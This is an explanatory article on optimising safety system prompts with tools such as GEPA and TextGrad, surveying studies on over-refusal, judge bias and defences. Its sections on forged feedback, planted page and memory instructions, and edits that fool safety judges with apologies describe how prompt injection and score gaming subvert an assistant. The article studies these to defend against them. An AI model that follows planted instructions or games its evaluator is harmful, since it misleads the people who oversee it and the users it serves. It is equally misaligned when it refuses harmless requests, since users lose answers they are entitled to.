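| MIPROv2 | A summary of the task, and successful examples | Combinations that a statistical model favours |
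| GEPA | Traces, scores and written feedback | Any undominated prompt that is best on some case |

### GEPA's published results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, including competition maths, questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and a privacy task. They used a small open model, Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. On Qwen they also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. The table gives the average scores:

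| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.1 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | – |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

On Qwen, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA used most of its rollouts to check candidate prompts against the selection set, and needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training cases to reach its best prompts. All the GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total. But GRPO scored higher on the AIME competition problems, with 38% to GEPA's 32%.

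Merging helped GPT-4.1 mini slightly but hurt Qwen. On a test of following precise instructions, it lowered Qwen's score from 38.6 to 28.2, below the original prompt's 36.9. Agrawal and colleagues suspect merging came at the wrong time in the search.

The results suggest that written feedback explains only part of GEPA's lead. TextGrad received the same kind of feedback and scored 59.1, almost the same as MIPROv2, which learns from scores. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA with Qwen on four of the benchmarks, always developing the prompt with the highest average. That version averaged 54.9, close to MIPROv2's 55.1 on the same tasks. With the Pareto front, GEPA reached 61.3. This evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests that keeping different kinds of candidate prompts matters at least as much as written feedback.

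### Comparisons from 2026

Later studies mostly find that GEPA improves on an unoptimised prompt, but often by much less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, compared it with their own method, in which an AI agent decides for itself what to test, when to go back to an earlier prompt and when to stop. Both methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the prompts and made the same number of calls to the model under optimisation. The scores are averages of three runs:

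| Benchmark | Original | GEPA | Li and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 46.0 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.2 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia questions) | 63.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (software tasks) | 35.6 | 42.2 | 53.3 |

The agent won all four comparisons, but only its lead on Terminal-Bench was large. GEPA added a surprisingly small 2.8 points on HotpotQA in Li and colleagues' study, while Agrawal and colleagues reported a rise from 38 to 69 with the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. Their starting prompts were extremely bare, and one only named the model's input and output fields. The two studies may also have built their question-answering systems differently, but a weak starting prompt leaves an optimiser much more to fix. A developer with a carefully written system prompt can probably expect a gain closer to Li and colleagues'.

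*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) offers clearer support. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0047). Manual prompt writing added 2 points, which could easily have been chance. Part of GEPA's gain came from teaching the model the expected answer format, such as exact values instead of decimals. In the search tree, the Pareto front kept one candidate available as a parent despite its lower overall score. But the study used only one optimisation run, and another might have produced a different result.

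GEPA can also fail to improve a prompt. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used it to try to make Qwen3 8B endorse users' actions only when people had done so in response to the same prompt. With 1,000 training prompts, another 1,000 for validation and a budget of about 8,000 scored responses, GEPA never found an instruction that improved on the original. The score was simply whether the model's label matched the human one, which gives a rewriting model little information. The large validation set may also have restricted the search, since each full test of a candidate would use an eighth of the budget.

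*p1* (2026), which presents a competing method, likewise found that GEPA performed close to the unoptimised model on a varied set of reasoning tasks. It attributes this to a weak learning signal when the tasks are too different, and argues that GEPA tends to memorise its training examples.

Some failures require changes to the system around the prompts. *FAPO* (2026) describes an optimiser that usually outscored GEPA, and on two benchmarks it did so by making such changes. On HoVer, where the system has to find documents to check a claim, it added rounds of searching. Fixing the garden shop's wrong product label also requires a repair to the search.

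Studies also disagree about whether an optimised prompt works on another model. Agrawal and colleagues moved prompts optimised for Qwen to GPT-4.1 mini and still gained 9 points on average. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found large gains on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used in the optimisation, but hand-written prompts did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The published percentages are consistent with tests of only 36 questions each, so one question could change a score by almost 3 points. A developer who changes models should compare the old and new prompts again.

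### Why prompts grow

Optimisation tends to make prompts longer. In *Beyond the Answer*, GEPA's final prompt was often about twice as long as the first. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA on a prompt for a model that reviews another model's tool calls. The prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens, and the two reported scores rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points.

Prompts tend to grow under this procedure because each batch contains failures, and the easiest response to a failure is to add a rule about it. Deleting a sentence rarely fixes anything in the batch and might break a case that used to pass. If the score doesn't depend on prompt length, a useless paragraph doesn't lower it. GEPA's own instruction also encourages growth by telling the rewriting model to find and include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task".

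Agrawal and colleagues show successive prompts from their privacy task, in which a model rewrites a user's request so that an outside model can help without learning personal details. The first prompt is two sentences long and scored 82.3. The next is a long list of instructions and scored 91.0. Two further rewrites scored 94.4 and 94.7, so the last one added little.

The last prompt printed also contains what looks like a person's full name, apparently taken from a training request, as an example of something to remove. Anything in a failure may end up in the system prompt, so the garden shop could leak a customer's details in the same way unless the details in its stored cases are already invented.

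An optimiser doesn't always make a prompt longer. OPRO writes new prompts instead of patching an old one, and one of its best prompts for school maths was "Break this down." GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, because MIPROv2 includes worked examples, which take up even more space than GEPA's rules.

But a longer prompt takes more compute on every request. If the shop's prompt grew by 1,241 tokens, as the reviewer's prompt did, the model would process another 12.4 million tokens over 10,000 requests. More rules may also be harder to follow, as Mu and colleagues found when they put up to 20 in one prompt. Peng and colleagues had the optimiser remove redundant phrases and simplify sentences as it worked. The shop could do something similar by deleting one added rule at a time, rerunning the selection set, and leaving out any rule whose removal doesn't change the results.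 It would need to run each case several times, because a single result could be due to chance, and it should keep any rule that guards against a rare but serious failure that the selection set doesn't cover.

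## What the optimiser is rewarded for, and how that signal goes wrong

A prompt optimiser keeps changes that raise its score, so a fault in the score affects the prompt. The score may ignore something the developer cares about, such as whether customers with harmless questions get an answer. It may also include the judge's mistakes, or feedback that an attacker has forged.

### Failures alone reward refusal

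Suppose the garden shop's optimisation set consists of 60 confirmed failures, all of which a refusal would have avoided. Each prompt's score is the share of these cases that pass. The shop also has 100 harmless questions, but the optimiser has no access to them.

| Prompt | Attacks handled correctly, out of 60 | Optimiser's score | Harmless questions answered, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0% | 97 |
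| Specific rules against the attacks found | 48 | 80% | 94 |
| "Decline every request" | 60 | 100% | 0 |

A refusal passes every case in the set, so a useless prompt that refuses every request gets a perfect score. A language model is unlikely to propose that prompt outright, but smaller changes benefit from the same flaw. For example, replacing "harmful" with "potentially harmful" will probably raise the score and is very unlikely to lower it.

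Testing a model on harmless requests shows the problem. *XSTest* (2023) is a standard collection of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. *Safe Transformer* (2026) used it to test a model with a built-in safety classifier. The model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of the safe ones. For example, it refused to explain how to kill (stop) a Python process.

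Adding harmless cases to the optimisation set helps if there are enough of them. Suppose the shop adds ten, and the prompt with specific rules answers nine. That prompt now passes 57 of 70 cases (81%), but the prompt that declines everything passes 60 (86%) and still scores higher. With 60 harmless cases, the prompt with specific rules would score about 87% and the one that declines everything 50%. The number of harmless cases therefore determines how much usefulness counts towards the score, even if the developer never meant to set a weight.

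### Three ways to combine safety and usefulness

Suppose the optimiser has produced two good candidates for the shop:

| | Gentle prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 8% | 2% |
| Over-refusal rate | 3% | 12% |

The simplest objective is a weighted sum. If a is the ASR, r the over-refusal rate and w the weight on safety, a prompt's score is

w(1 − a) + (1 − w)(1 − r)

The gentle prompt wins 94.5% to 93% with equal weights (w = 0.5), but the strict prompt wins 95% to 93.5% with w = 0.7. They tie at w = 0.6, so the developer needs a good reason for choosing one weight over another.

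One way to choose between the prompts is to estimate how each would perform in deployment. Suppose 10,000 requests include 50 attacks and 500 harmless questions that resemble attacks, and neither prompt refuses any of the rest. The gentle prompt would produce 4 harmful responses and 15 wrong refusals, while the strict prompt would produce 1 harmful response and 60 wrong refusals. The strict prompt prevents three harmful responses but adds 45 wrong refusals, so it is better only if a harmful response is more than 15 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That is surely true of a recipe for poison, but it may not be true of an unauthorised 10% discount.

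A sum can also hide an extreme result. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) ranks defences by the average of their ASR and over-refusal rate. One defence had an ASR of 5.46% but refused 75.96% of harmless requests, which averages to 40.7%. A defence that failed on 41% of attacks and refused 41% of harmless requests would get almost the same score but cause very different problems.

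A developer can avoid such extremes by setting a limit on over-refusal and choosing the safest prompt within it:

minimise a, subject to r ≤ r_max

The shop would choose the gentle prompt with a 5% limit and the strict one with a 15% limit. Either limit rules out blanket refusal. But the optimiser gets no reward for staying well below the limit, so over-refusal will tend to rise to it. Results near the limit also depend on luck. A prompt with a true over-refusal rate of exactly 5% will refuse six or more of 100 questions about 38% of the time.

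The third approach is to keep a Pareto front, as GEPA does, but compare prompts by these two rates instead of case by case. Both of the shop's candidates are on the front. A prompt with an ASR of 9% and an over-refusal rate of 12% would not be on it, since both candidates dominate that prompt.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), which is about training models, favours separate measures of safety and helpfulness over "ad-hoc scalarization", an improvised single score. The drawback is that a Pareto front can contain several prompts, with no single best one. The front may even include the prompt that declines everything, since no other prompt can have a lower ASR. The shop could first discard any prompt above its over-refusal limit, then have a person choose from the front of those that remain.

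### The measured cost of safety instructions

Early tests found that safety instructions in a system prompt could make a model refuse more safe prompts. In *XSTest*, a Mistral model without a safety system prompt fully refused two of the 250 safe prompts. With one, it fully refused 24 and partly refused another 23.

*OR-Bench* (2024), a larger benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, found that a prompt asking for helpful and safe behaviour increased these refusals more in some models than in others. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused around 20% more toxic prompts but only 10% more harmless ones.

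These models are old, and refusal rates alone don't show whether an instruction helped the model recognise harmful requests or just made it refuse more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the assistant refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

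c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is about 1.96. A higher d′ means that the assistant's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c, called the criterion, means that it refuses more readily.

If an attack succeeds whenever the shop's assistant doesn't refuse it, the gentle prompt has H = 92% and F = 3%, which gives a d′ of 3.29 and a criterion of 0.24. The strict prompt has a d′ of 3.23 and a criterion of −0.44. It refuses more attacks and more harmless questions, but is no better at telling them apart.

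Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses and have less effect on how well it distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. They tested 72 prompts on 13 models, with nine prompts for each of eight aims, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or clarifying unclear ones. The average criterion, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.55 with the prompts for answering directly and 0.30 with the prompts for refusing, and it fell in every model. At a d′ (discriminability) of 2.4, about average for the study, this change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

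The prompt's aim had a smaller and less consistent effect on d′, which depended much more on the model. Detailed instructions didn't reliably improve d′ either. When Gupta and Tanwisuth replaced vague instructions with explicit conditions and a rule for uncertain cases, the average criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.36, but d′ barely changed. An optimiser that keeps making a safety rule more explicit could therefore be lowering ASR mostly by making the model refuse more often.

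The study has some weaknesses. Its judge was a small Llama model that saw only the responses, and it agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 responses. About a third of all responses asked for clarification, which the analysis counts as not refusing, even though a clarifying question isn't harmful compliance. The study tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on only 28 to 30 requests each, so it provides little evidence about the newest models. Each prompt also had only one aim, whereas a real shop's system prompt has several.

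Comparisons between models give conflicting evidence on how closely safety and over-refusal are linked. *OR-Bench* found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often models refused toxic prompts and how often they refused safe ones. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models.

*OR-Bench* counted refusals of both harmless and harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted a response to a harmful prompt as a failure only if its content was unsafe, so a model could engage with a harmful request without failing. Al Hasan and Biswas also included some poorly calibrated small models. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of harmful ones, whereas the rates for Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.8% and 0.16%. Some systems can therefore do better than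 others on both measures, although Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that changing the model is more likely to achieve this than changing the prompt.

Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges measured over-refusal very similarly but often disagreed about harmful compliance. In a score that combines usefulness and safety, the usefulness half may therefore be more reliable.

### Pleasing the judge

Suppose the shop's current prompt produces harmful responses to 20 of 100 attacks, and the judge flags all 20. The optimiser tests two edits. One adds a rule that prevents eight of the harmful responses. The other tells the assistant to begin with an apology and a warning, which prevents none but causes the judge to miss 12.

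| | Harmful responses | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 20 | 20% |
| Sensible rule | 12 | 12% |
| Apology and warning | 20 | 8% |

The optimiser keeps the apology, but the assistant is as dangerous as before. This can happen even if the model that writes the edits isn't trying to cheat. If it proposes enough edits, some may happen to exploit a weakness in the judge, and the selection step favours those. If each edit has a 2% chance of exploiting one, there is a 55% chance that at least one in a run of 40 will. Written feedback can make this more likely. If the judge's explanations favour disclaimers, the rewriting model's edits will probably ask for more of them.

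Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured how much an apology can affect safety judges. They gave 11 general models pairs of responses and asked which was safer, or whether they were tied. In one test, the second response was a copy of the first with an apology added at the start. The right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the apologetic copy. This is the source of the widely quoted finding that an apology can shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%.

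That figure is an extreme case. The score is the apologetic copy's share of wins minus its share of losses, and it varied widely between judges. It was 66% for Llama 3 70B and about zero for Command R Plus, while Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points. When the researchers compared responses from two different models and added an apology to all of one model's responses, that model's win rate rose by at most 15 points. The win rate still shifted by more than two points with nine of the 11 judges, which could be enough to reverse a close comparison between prompts.

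The judges were models from 2023 and 2024 that chose between two responses, while the judge in the shop's loop labels one response at a time. The 15 points therefore don't measure a change in ASR. But Eiras and colleagues found a similar weakness in judges that label single responses, in a test with added harmless text.

Choosing a judge that agrees with people may not solve the problem. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with human raters were not necessarily less sensitive to such additions. If most safe responses in the human-labelled set begin with "I'm sorry", a judge can score well by recognising apologies.

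There is less evidence about what happens when a search runs against a judge for a long time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several attacks as they searched for more effective inputs, and found that human ratings of the responses stayed roughly flat. The researchers suspect that the searches were exploiting noise in the judges. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so the result doesn't clearly show that the attacks learned to fool them. The study also looked only at attacks, and an optimiser that edits system prompts may behave differently.

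### Corrupted feedback

In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested what a prompt optimiser does when its feedback is incomplete or false. They used TextGrad, which rewrites a prompt in response to written criticism, with GPT-4.1 as both the assistant and the rewriting model. The starting prompt was "You are a helpful assistant."

The researchers divided HarmBench's harmful requests into 100 for optimisation and 300 for testing. Each run had 50 steps with ten requests per step. A separate model scored the responses, and TextGrad's instructions were to improve helpfulness. The researchers measured the ASR on the test requests with the HarmBench classifier and some exact rules. Their main result for each run is

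ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

which is the highest ASR at any step minus the ASR at the start. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1, where some changes differ slightly from the other two columns because of rounding:

| Feedback to the optimiser | ASR at start | Highest ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| Another helpfulness score, less mixed with safety | 8% | 24% | +16 |
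| Correctness score | 8% | 27% | +18 |
| Harmfulness score in place of helpfulness | 7% | 54% | +48 |
| Helpfulness score, with forged ratings in the requests | 7% | 30% | +23 |
| Correctness score, with forged ratings | 8% | 56% | +48 |
| Helpfulness score, with forged ratings and 90% mostly harmless requests | 8% | 18% | +10 |
| Helpfulness score, with forged ratings and the users' text marked | 7% | 15% | +7 |

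With the first helpfulness score, the system became slightly safer even though every request was harmful. After the first batch, the rewriting model added instructions to refuse such requests. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this score partly reflected safety, so they tried two others that reflected it less. The attack success rate then rose by 16 and 18 points. Nobody had tampered with these two scores, and a developer could easily choose either one in good faith.

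This result matters for any loop that optimises on collected failures, because the optimisation set may also contain only attacks. The optimiser learns to refuse too much if the score counts only refusals, and it may learn to answer the attacks if the score counts only how well the assistant answers.

In the next experiment, the researchers replaced the helpfulness score with a harmfulness score but still told TextGrad to improve helpfulness. An attacker could do something similar by taking control of an outside scoring service. The ASR reached 54%, and the result was similar with Trace, an optimiser that works quite differently. With GPT-5.1 as both assistant and rewriting model, the ASR rose from 1% to 24%, so a more capable model reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

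The attacker forged the ratings without access to the scoring system, by adding text to requests. This text imitated feedback and made harmful responses look successful. The optimiser received it along with the genuine scores and did not distinguish between them. When only a tenth of the requests came from the attacker, the attack was less effective but still raised the attack success rate by ten points. An application that optimises its prompt on live conversations could be vulnerable to this attack, because any customer can write text that ends up in the next batch.

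As a defence, Zhao and colleagues put markers around each user's text so that the optimiser could tell it apart from real feedback. This cut the increase from 23 points to 7, and the average helpfulness score recovered from 0.57 to 0.61, the same as without an attack. But the highest ASR was still 15%, compared with 5% without forged ratings.

The researchers ran each experiment only once. Peng and colleagues got very different results when they repeated TextGrad-style runs on school maths, so the exact figures could easily change if the experiments were rerun. The measure takes the worst of 50 steps, which is reasonable for a warning about risk because a developer might stop at any of them. But it overstates the harm from a typical stopping point, and random variation alone can produce a small rise. If rewording the prompt moved the ASR up and down by about 1.5 points, the highest of 50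 readings would tend to be around 3 points above the average. That is far too little to explain the increases of 16 points or more, but the difference between a rise of 7 points and one of 10 isn't convincing.

The helpfulness run is more reassuring by the same measure, since even its worst step was safer than the start. However, the results don't include over-refusal, and the prompt may have become safer partly by making the assistant refuse harmless requests too.

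### Protecting the signal

The shop can keep labels in a field that only its judge and reviewers can change, and mark where each customer's text begins and ends before the optimiser reads it. The judge's explanations need the same care because they may quote the customer. Since markers didn't fully stop the attack, the shop should also have people review live conversations before adding them to the optimisation set.

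Using several independent scores makes it harder for one inaccurate score to determine the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for large disagreements between scores, but didn't test the idea. The shop could use separate judges for policy violations, refusals of harmless requests and factual correctness, and require a minimum score from each. Averaging the scores would be a weaker safeguard. A prompt with scores of 60, 95 and a falsely high 100 averages 85, so it would beat a prompt with accurate scores of 80, 85 and 80. Requiring at least 75 on every score would reject the first prompt.

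Using several judges helps less if they share a weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got their best results from a panel of three judges, which they chose partly because some of the judges' biases ran in opposite directions. The panel was less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected it. They also suggest asking judges narrower questions. The shop could ask whether a response names a substance that would harm a cat, rather than whether the response is safe. At least one judge should play no part in the optimisation, so that its verdict on the final prompt is a fairer test.

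Someone should also read every prompt change before deployment. This would have caught the worst prompts in Zhao and colleagues' study, which were in plain English. One told the assistant to ignore its safety rules, and another made the evaluation score the only reason to refuse anything. The prompt from the forged ratings was less obviously harmful because it told the assistant to minimise refusals, which is also a sensible change when customers can't get advice about greenfly.

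The reviewer therefore needs to see which cases led to each new line. If the line came from the greenfly question, it may be a good repair that needs narrower wording. If it came from a request with a rating written inside it, the shop should reject the edit and remove that request from the optimisation set.

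## What optimised safety prompts have achieved and what they cannot fix

Most of the additions that researchers have optimised to make models safer aren't system prompts. Some are unreadable lists of numbers, and others are rewritten versions of the user's message. A developer who rents a model can use only some of them.

### Three methods from 2024

Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) puts a fixed string of tokens before the user's message. It tunes the string on attacks and harmless requests together, so that the assistant stays useful. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) puts its string after the message and doesn't rely on known attacks. It alternates between searching for an attack that defeats the current string and searching for a string that defeats that attack.

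A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) adjusts such numbers directly instead of changing the safety prompt's wording. It estimates which direction in the model's internal representations corresponds to refusing, then searches for numbers that push harmful requests in that direction and harmless ones the opposite way.

PAT and RPO produce text that a developer can paste into any application, but their search over tokens does not select for sentences that a person would understand. The search also usually needs the model's gradients, so a developer who rents a model would have to run the search on an open model, and the resulting string might not work on the rented one. DRO's result is not text, so only someone who runs the model can insert it.

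Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, compared all three with their own method, DDPO, on five open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used nine kinds of attack with 230 requests each, 500 harmless prompts that look dangerous, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Averaging their results over the five models gives:

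| Defence | ASR | Harmless prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 88.5% | 55.6% |
| PAT | 33.4% | 81.2% | 42.3% |
| RPO | 27.7% | 67.8% | 39.4% |
| DRO | 25.4% | 89.5% | 39.7% |
| DDPO | 0.8% | 95.4% | 55.0% |

Some models' results were far from the averages. On Vicuna, RPO cut the ASR from 35% to 3%, but the model then answered only 12% of the harmless prompts and scored 26% on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%. On OpenChat, the ASR was 71% with or without RPO.

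These figures come from researchers who are promoting a rival method and don't name the judge that counted the successful attacks. The models tested are also old.

### A new addition for each request

In Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO), Obidov and colleagues first find the layer where the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests differ most, typically 62% to 81% of the way through the model. A small neural network takes the representation of a request at that layer and produces one list of numbers, which the remaining layers process together with the request. Training changes only the small network, which learns to produce numbers that make the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones usefully.

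The researchers also trained a version that inserts the same list of numbers for every request. With this fixed version, the ASR was 47% on Vicuna and 79% on OpenChat, which is worse than no defence. With DDPO, it was below 1% on both models. A single fixed addition may therefore not work well for every request, at least when it is made of numbers rather than instructions.

DDPO was trained on only two kinds of attack, and it also worked against the other seven. But the garden shop can't use it, because the shop can't access the inside of the model it rents. Even a developer with access would find DDPO hard to correct, because if it made the assistant refuse the greenfly question, there would be no sentence to edit.

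### Rewriting the customer's message

Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, train a small second model to rewrite each user's message before it reaches the main model. The main model and its system prompt stay unchanged, so the method works even with a model accessed through an API.

The rewriter first learns to recover the plain harmful request from a disguised version. It then learns by trial and error to write messages that lead the main model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. Many attacks send a long series of slightly different messages, so Kaneko and colleagues also update the rewriter during use, as the series arrives.

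Such a series can push the rewriter too far in one direction. The researchers therefore split each update, g, into a part that repeats the direction of earlier updates, g∥, and a part that is new, g⊥. They apply

g′ = λg∥ + g⊥

with λ = 0.01, so only 1% of the repeated part remains. Without this step, the ASR on Llama 3 was 10.9 points higher.

The researchers tested five attacks that learn from the model's earlier responses, using Llama Guard as one of the judges. On GPT-4o mini, which they label "GPT-4" in their tables, four of the attacks succeeded 62% to 73% of the time without a defence and 23% to 33% with it. The fifth needs access to the model's internals. On Llama 3 70B, the defence reduced the success rates of all five from 91–99% to 30–36%. In the test of PAIR on GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded 56% of the time against the best competing defence, 43% against the rewriter when it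 did not learn during use, and 30% when it did.

This is a large improvement, but about a third of the attacks still worked. Kaneko and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary tasks using perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to a good reference answer. Perplexity fell from 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o mini, so the rewriting seems to have helped, but this doesn't show how many harmless requests the model refused.

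Over-refusal matters here because the rewriter learns from refusals during use. It treats any request that the main model refuses as harmful, and the update makes a refusal more likely next time. If the shop's assistant wrongly refused a question about greenfly, the update would reinforce the mistake. A successful attack would trigger no update. Kaneko and colleagues mix in harmless examples from the original training data, which should limit the reinforcement of wrong refusals but doesn't help the rewriter learn from successful attacks.

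### SafeEvolve's acceptance rule

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method much closer to the shop's loop, because it edits readable text in response to recorded failures. The method is for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The text consists of a safety prompt and a collection of skills, which are short written procedures for particular situations. For each task, the software adds a few relevant skills to the prompt.

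One round of editing works like this:

1. Run the agent on a set of tasks with the current text. Some tasks are ordinary, some contain a harmful request from the user, and some have malicious instructions planted in a web page, email or file.
2. Group the results into categories of failure, such as following a planted instruction, repeating a useless tool call, or stopping as soon as an attack appears.
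3. Give a language model this evidence and have it edit either the safety prompt or the skills, but not both.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same tasks, with the same model, settings and scoring rules.
5. Accept the edit if it passes the test below, and store it with its evidence and the conditions for undoing it.

Changing one component at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in the scores. The new version replaces the old one only if

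J(new) ≥ J(old) + δ and G(new, old) = 1

J is the average score over the tasks, and δ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. G equals 1 if the edit passes all the guards.

The score depends on the type of task. An ordinary task earns credit for completion and a harmful request earns credit for a safe response. When a task contains a planted instruction, the score is

0.25U + 0.5S + 0.25US

where U measures whether the agent completed the user's task and S whether it resisted the attack. If both can only be 0 or 1, there are four possible scores:

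| Completed the task | Resisted the attack | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 |
| No | No | 0 |

In the shop example, the product page includes a review with an instruction for any assistant to offer 50% off. An assistant scores 1 if it answers the question about copper tape and offers no discount. It scores 0.5 if it refuses to use the page, so blanket refusal is no longer the best strategy.

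Suppose the shop's prompt averages 0.70 and δ is 0.02. The first edit reaches 0.71, a gain smaller than δ. The second reaches 0.75, but a planted instruction that used to fail now works, so the guards reject the edit. The third reaches 0.73 without causing any new problem, and the shop accepts it.

The guards reject an edit that introduces a successful attack, but they reject an edit that reduces performance on ordinary tasks only if the loss is large. Small losses could therefore add up over a series of accepted edits. Ten edits that each lost one percentage point would lose ten in total, even though each one passed. The shop could prevent this by also comparing each new version with the original.

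A strict guard can also reject good edits by chance. If the old prompt resisted 50 attacks and the new one has an independent 1% chance of failing on each, the new one will fail at least once about 39% of the time. Repeated runs would reveal these chance failures. Mao and colleagues don't give the value of δ they used, so a developer who copies the rule has to choose one.

Five of the ten skill updates in the main example passed the rule, and they added 21 skills to the original 26. Many of the accepted edits helped the agent finish its work after noticing an attack. The final safety prompt likewise differs from the first mainly in how it handles missing information and when it lets the agent continue. The main side effect was a small increase in responses that were safe but incomplete.

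### The results without training

The most prominent result is a fall in ASR from 2.37% to 0.79% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with planted instructions. That version of the system also trained the model, Qwen3.5 4B, to use the skills. Mao and colleagues separately tested the text with the model unchanged. The table includes their results on AgentHarm, where the harm score measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests:

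| Version | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDojo ordinary tasks completed | AgentHarm harm score | AgentHarm score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.37% | 59.79% | 56.45 | 83.09 |
| Prompt | 1.27% | 60.82% | 43.49 | 83.88 |
| Skills | 0.92% | 64.95% | 16.80 | 77.46 |
| Prompt and skills | 1.03% | 63.92% | 15.77 | 79.63 |
| Skills and training | 0.79% | 61.86% | 12.27 | 71.31 |

Skills alone account for about 90% of the improvement on both safety measures. The safety prompt alone accounts for about 70% of the fall in attack success rate but only 29% of the fall in the harm score. For this model, most of the gain didn't require training, but a better system prompt alone didn't produce all of it.

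Training also lowered the score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks by almost 12 points, a drop that the summary of the results plays down. The reported gain on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, from 59.79% to 61.86%, amounts to two more tasks out of 97.

The comparison separates the effect of the text from that of training, but it doesn't show how much the optimiser contributed. The base version used no skills, so the improvement includes the effect of the 26 skills that existed before the editing began. Three of these are general rules, such as treating outside content as evidence and not as instructions, and the editing never changed them. With only these three, the ASR on AgentDojo was 0.74%, slightly lower than with all 47. Adding the other 44 did lower the harm score from 30.59 to 16.80 and raise the share of tasks completed under attack from 56% to 61%.

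The test may also have given the agent information that a real assistant would not have. The template for the agent's instructions has fields for the type of task and the type of attack. If the researchers filled these in during testing, the agent knew which tasks contained an attack. The software can also use the type of task to select skills, which would give the agent the same unfair advantage.

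Mao and colleagues then kept editing the skills while they trained the model. The harm score was 27.02, more than twice the 12.27 from training with a fixed set of skills. On a second model, Qwen3 4B, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 6% instead of 72%. Some other scores improved, such as the share of tasks completed under attack on another benchmark. The researchers conclude that the edits need stronger overall checks, because an edit can help on the tasks used to approve it and still do harm elsewhere.

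### The same defence on different models

A defence that works on one model may fail on another. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for assistants that remember facts about their users between conversations. The attacker puts text in a document to make the assistant save a false memory, such as a preference for a certain brand. Without a defence, the main attack planted between 64% and nearly 100% of the false memories meant to change the assistant's views or behaviour, depending on the model.

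The researchers compared four ways of changing the prompt. The first added hand-written instructions not to save memories because a document asks for them. The second used GEPA to improve those instructions. The third put markers around outside content and added a strict reminder not to save memories from it, and the fourth combined the markers with the hand-written instructions. The table shows how often an attack still planted a false memory after the attacker had adapted it to the defence:

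| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 93.2% | 90.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| GEPA | 2.6% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 25.2% |
| Markers | 84.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 67.4% |
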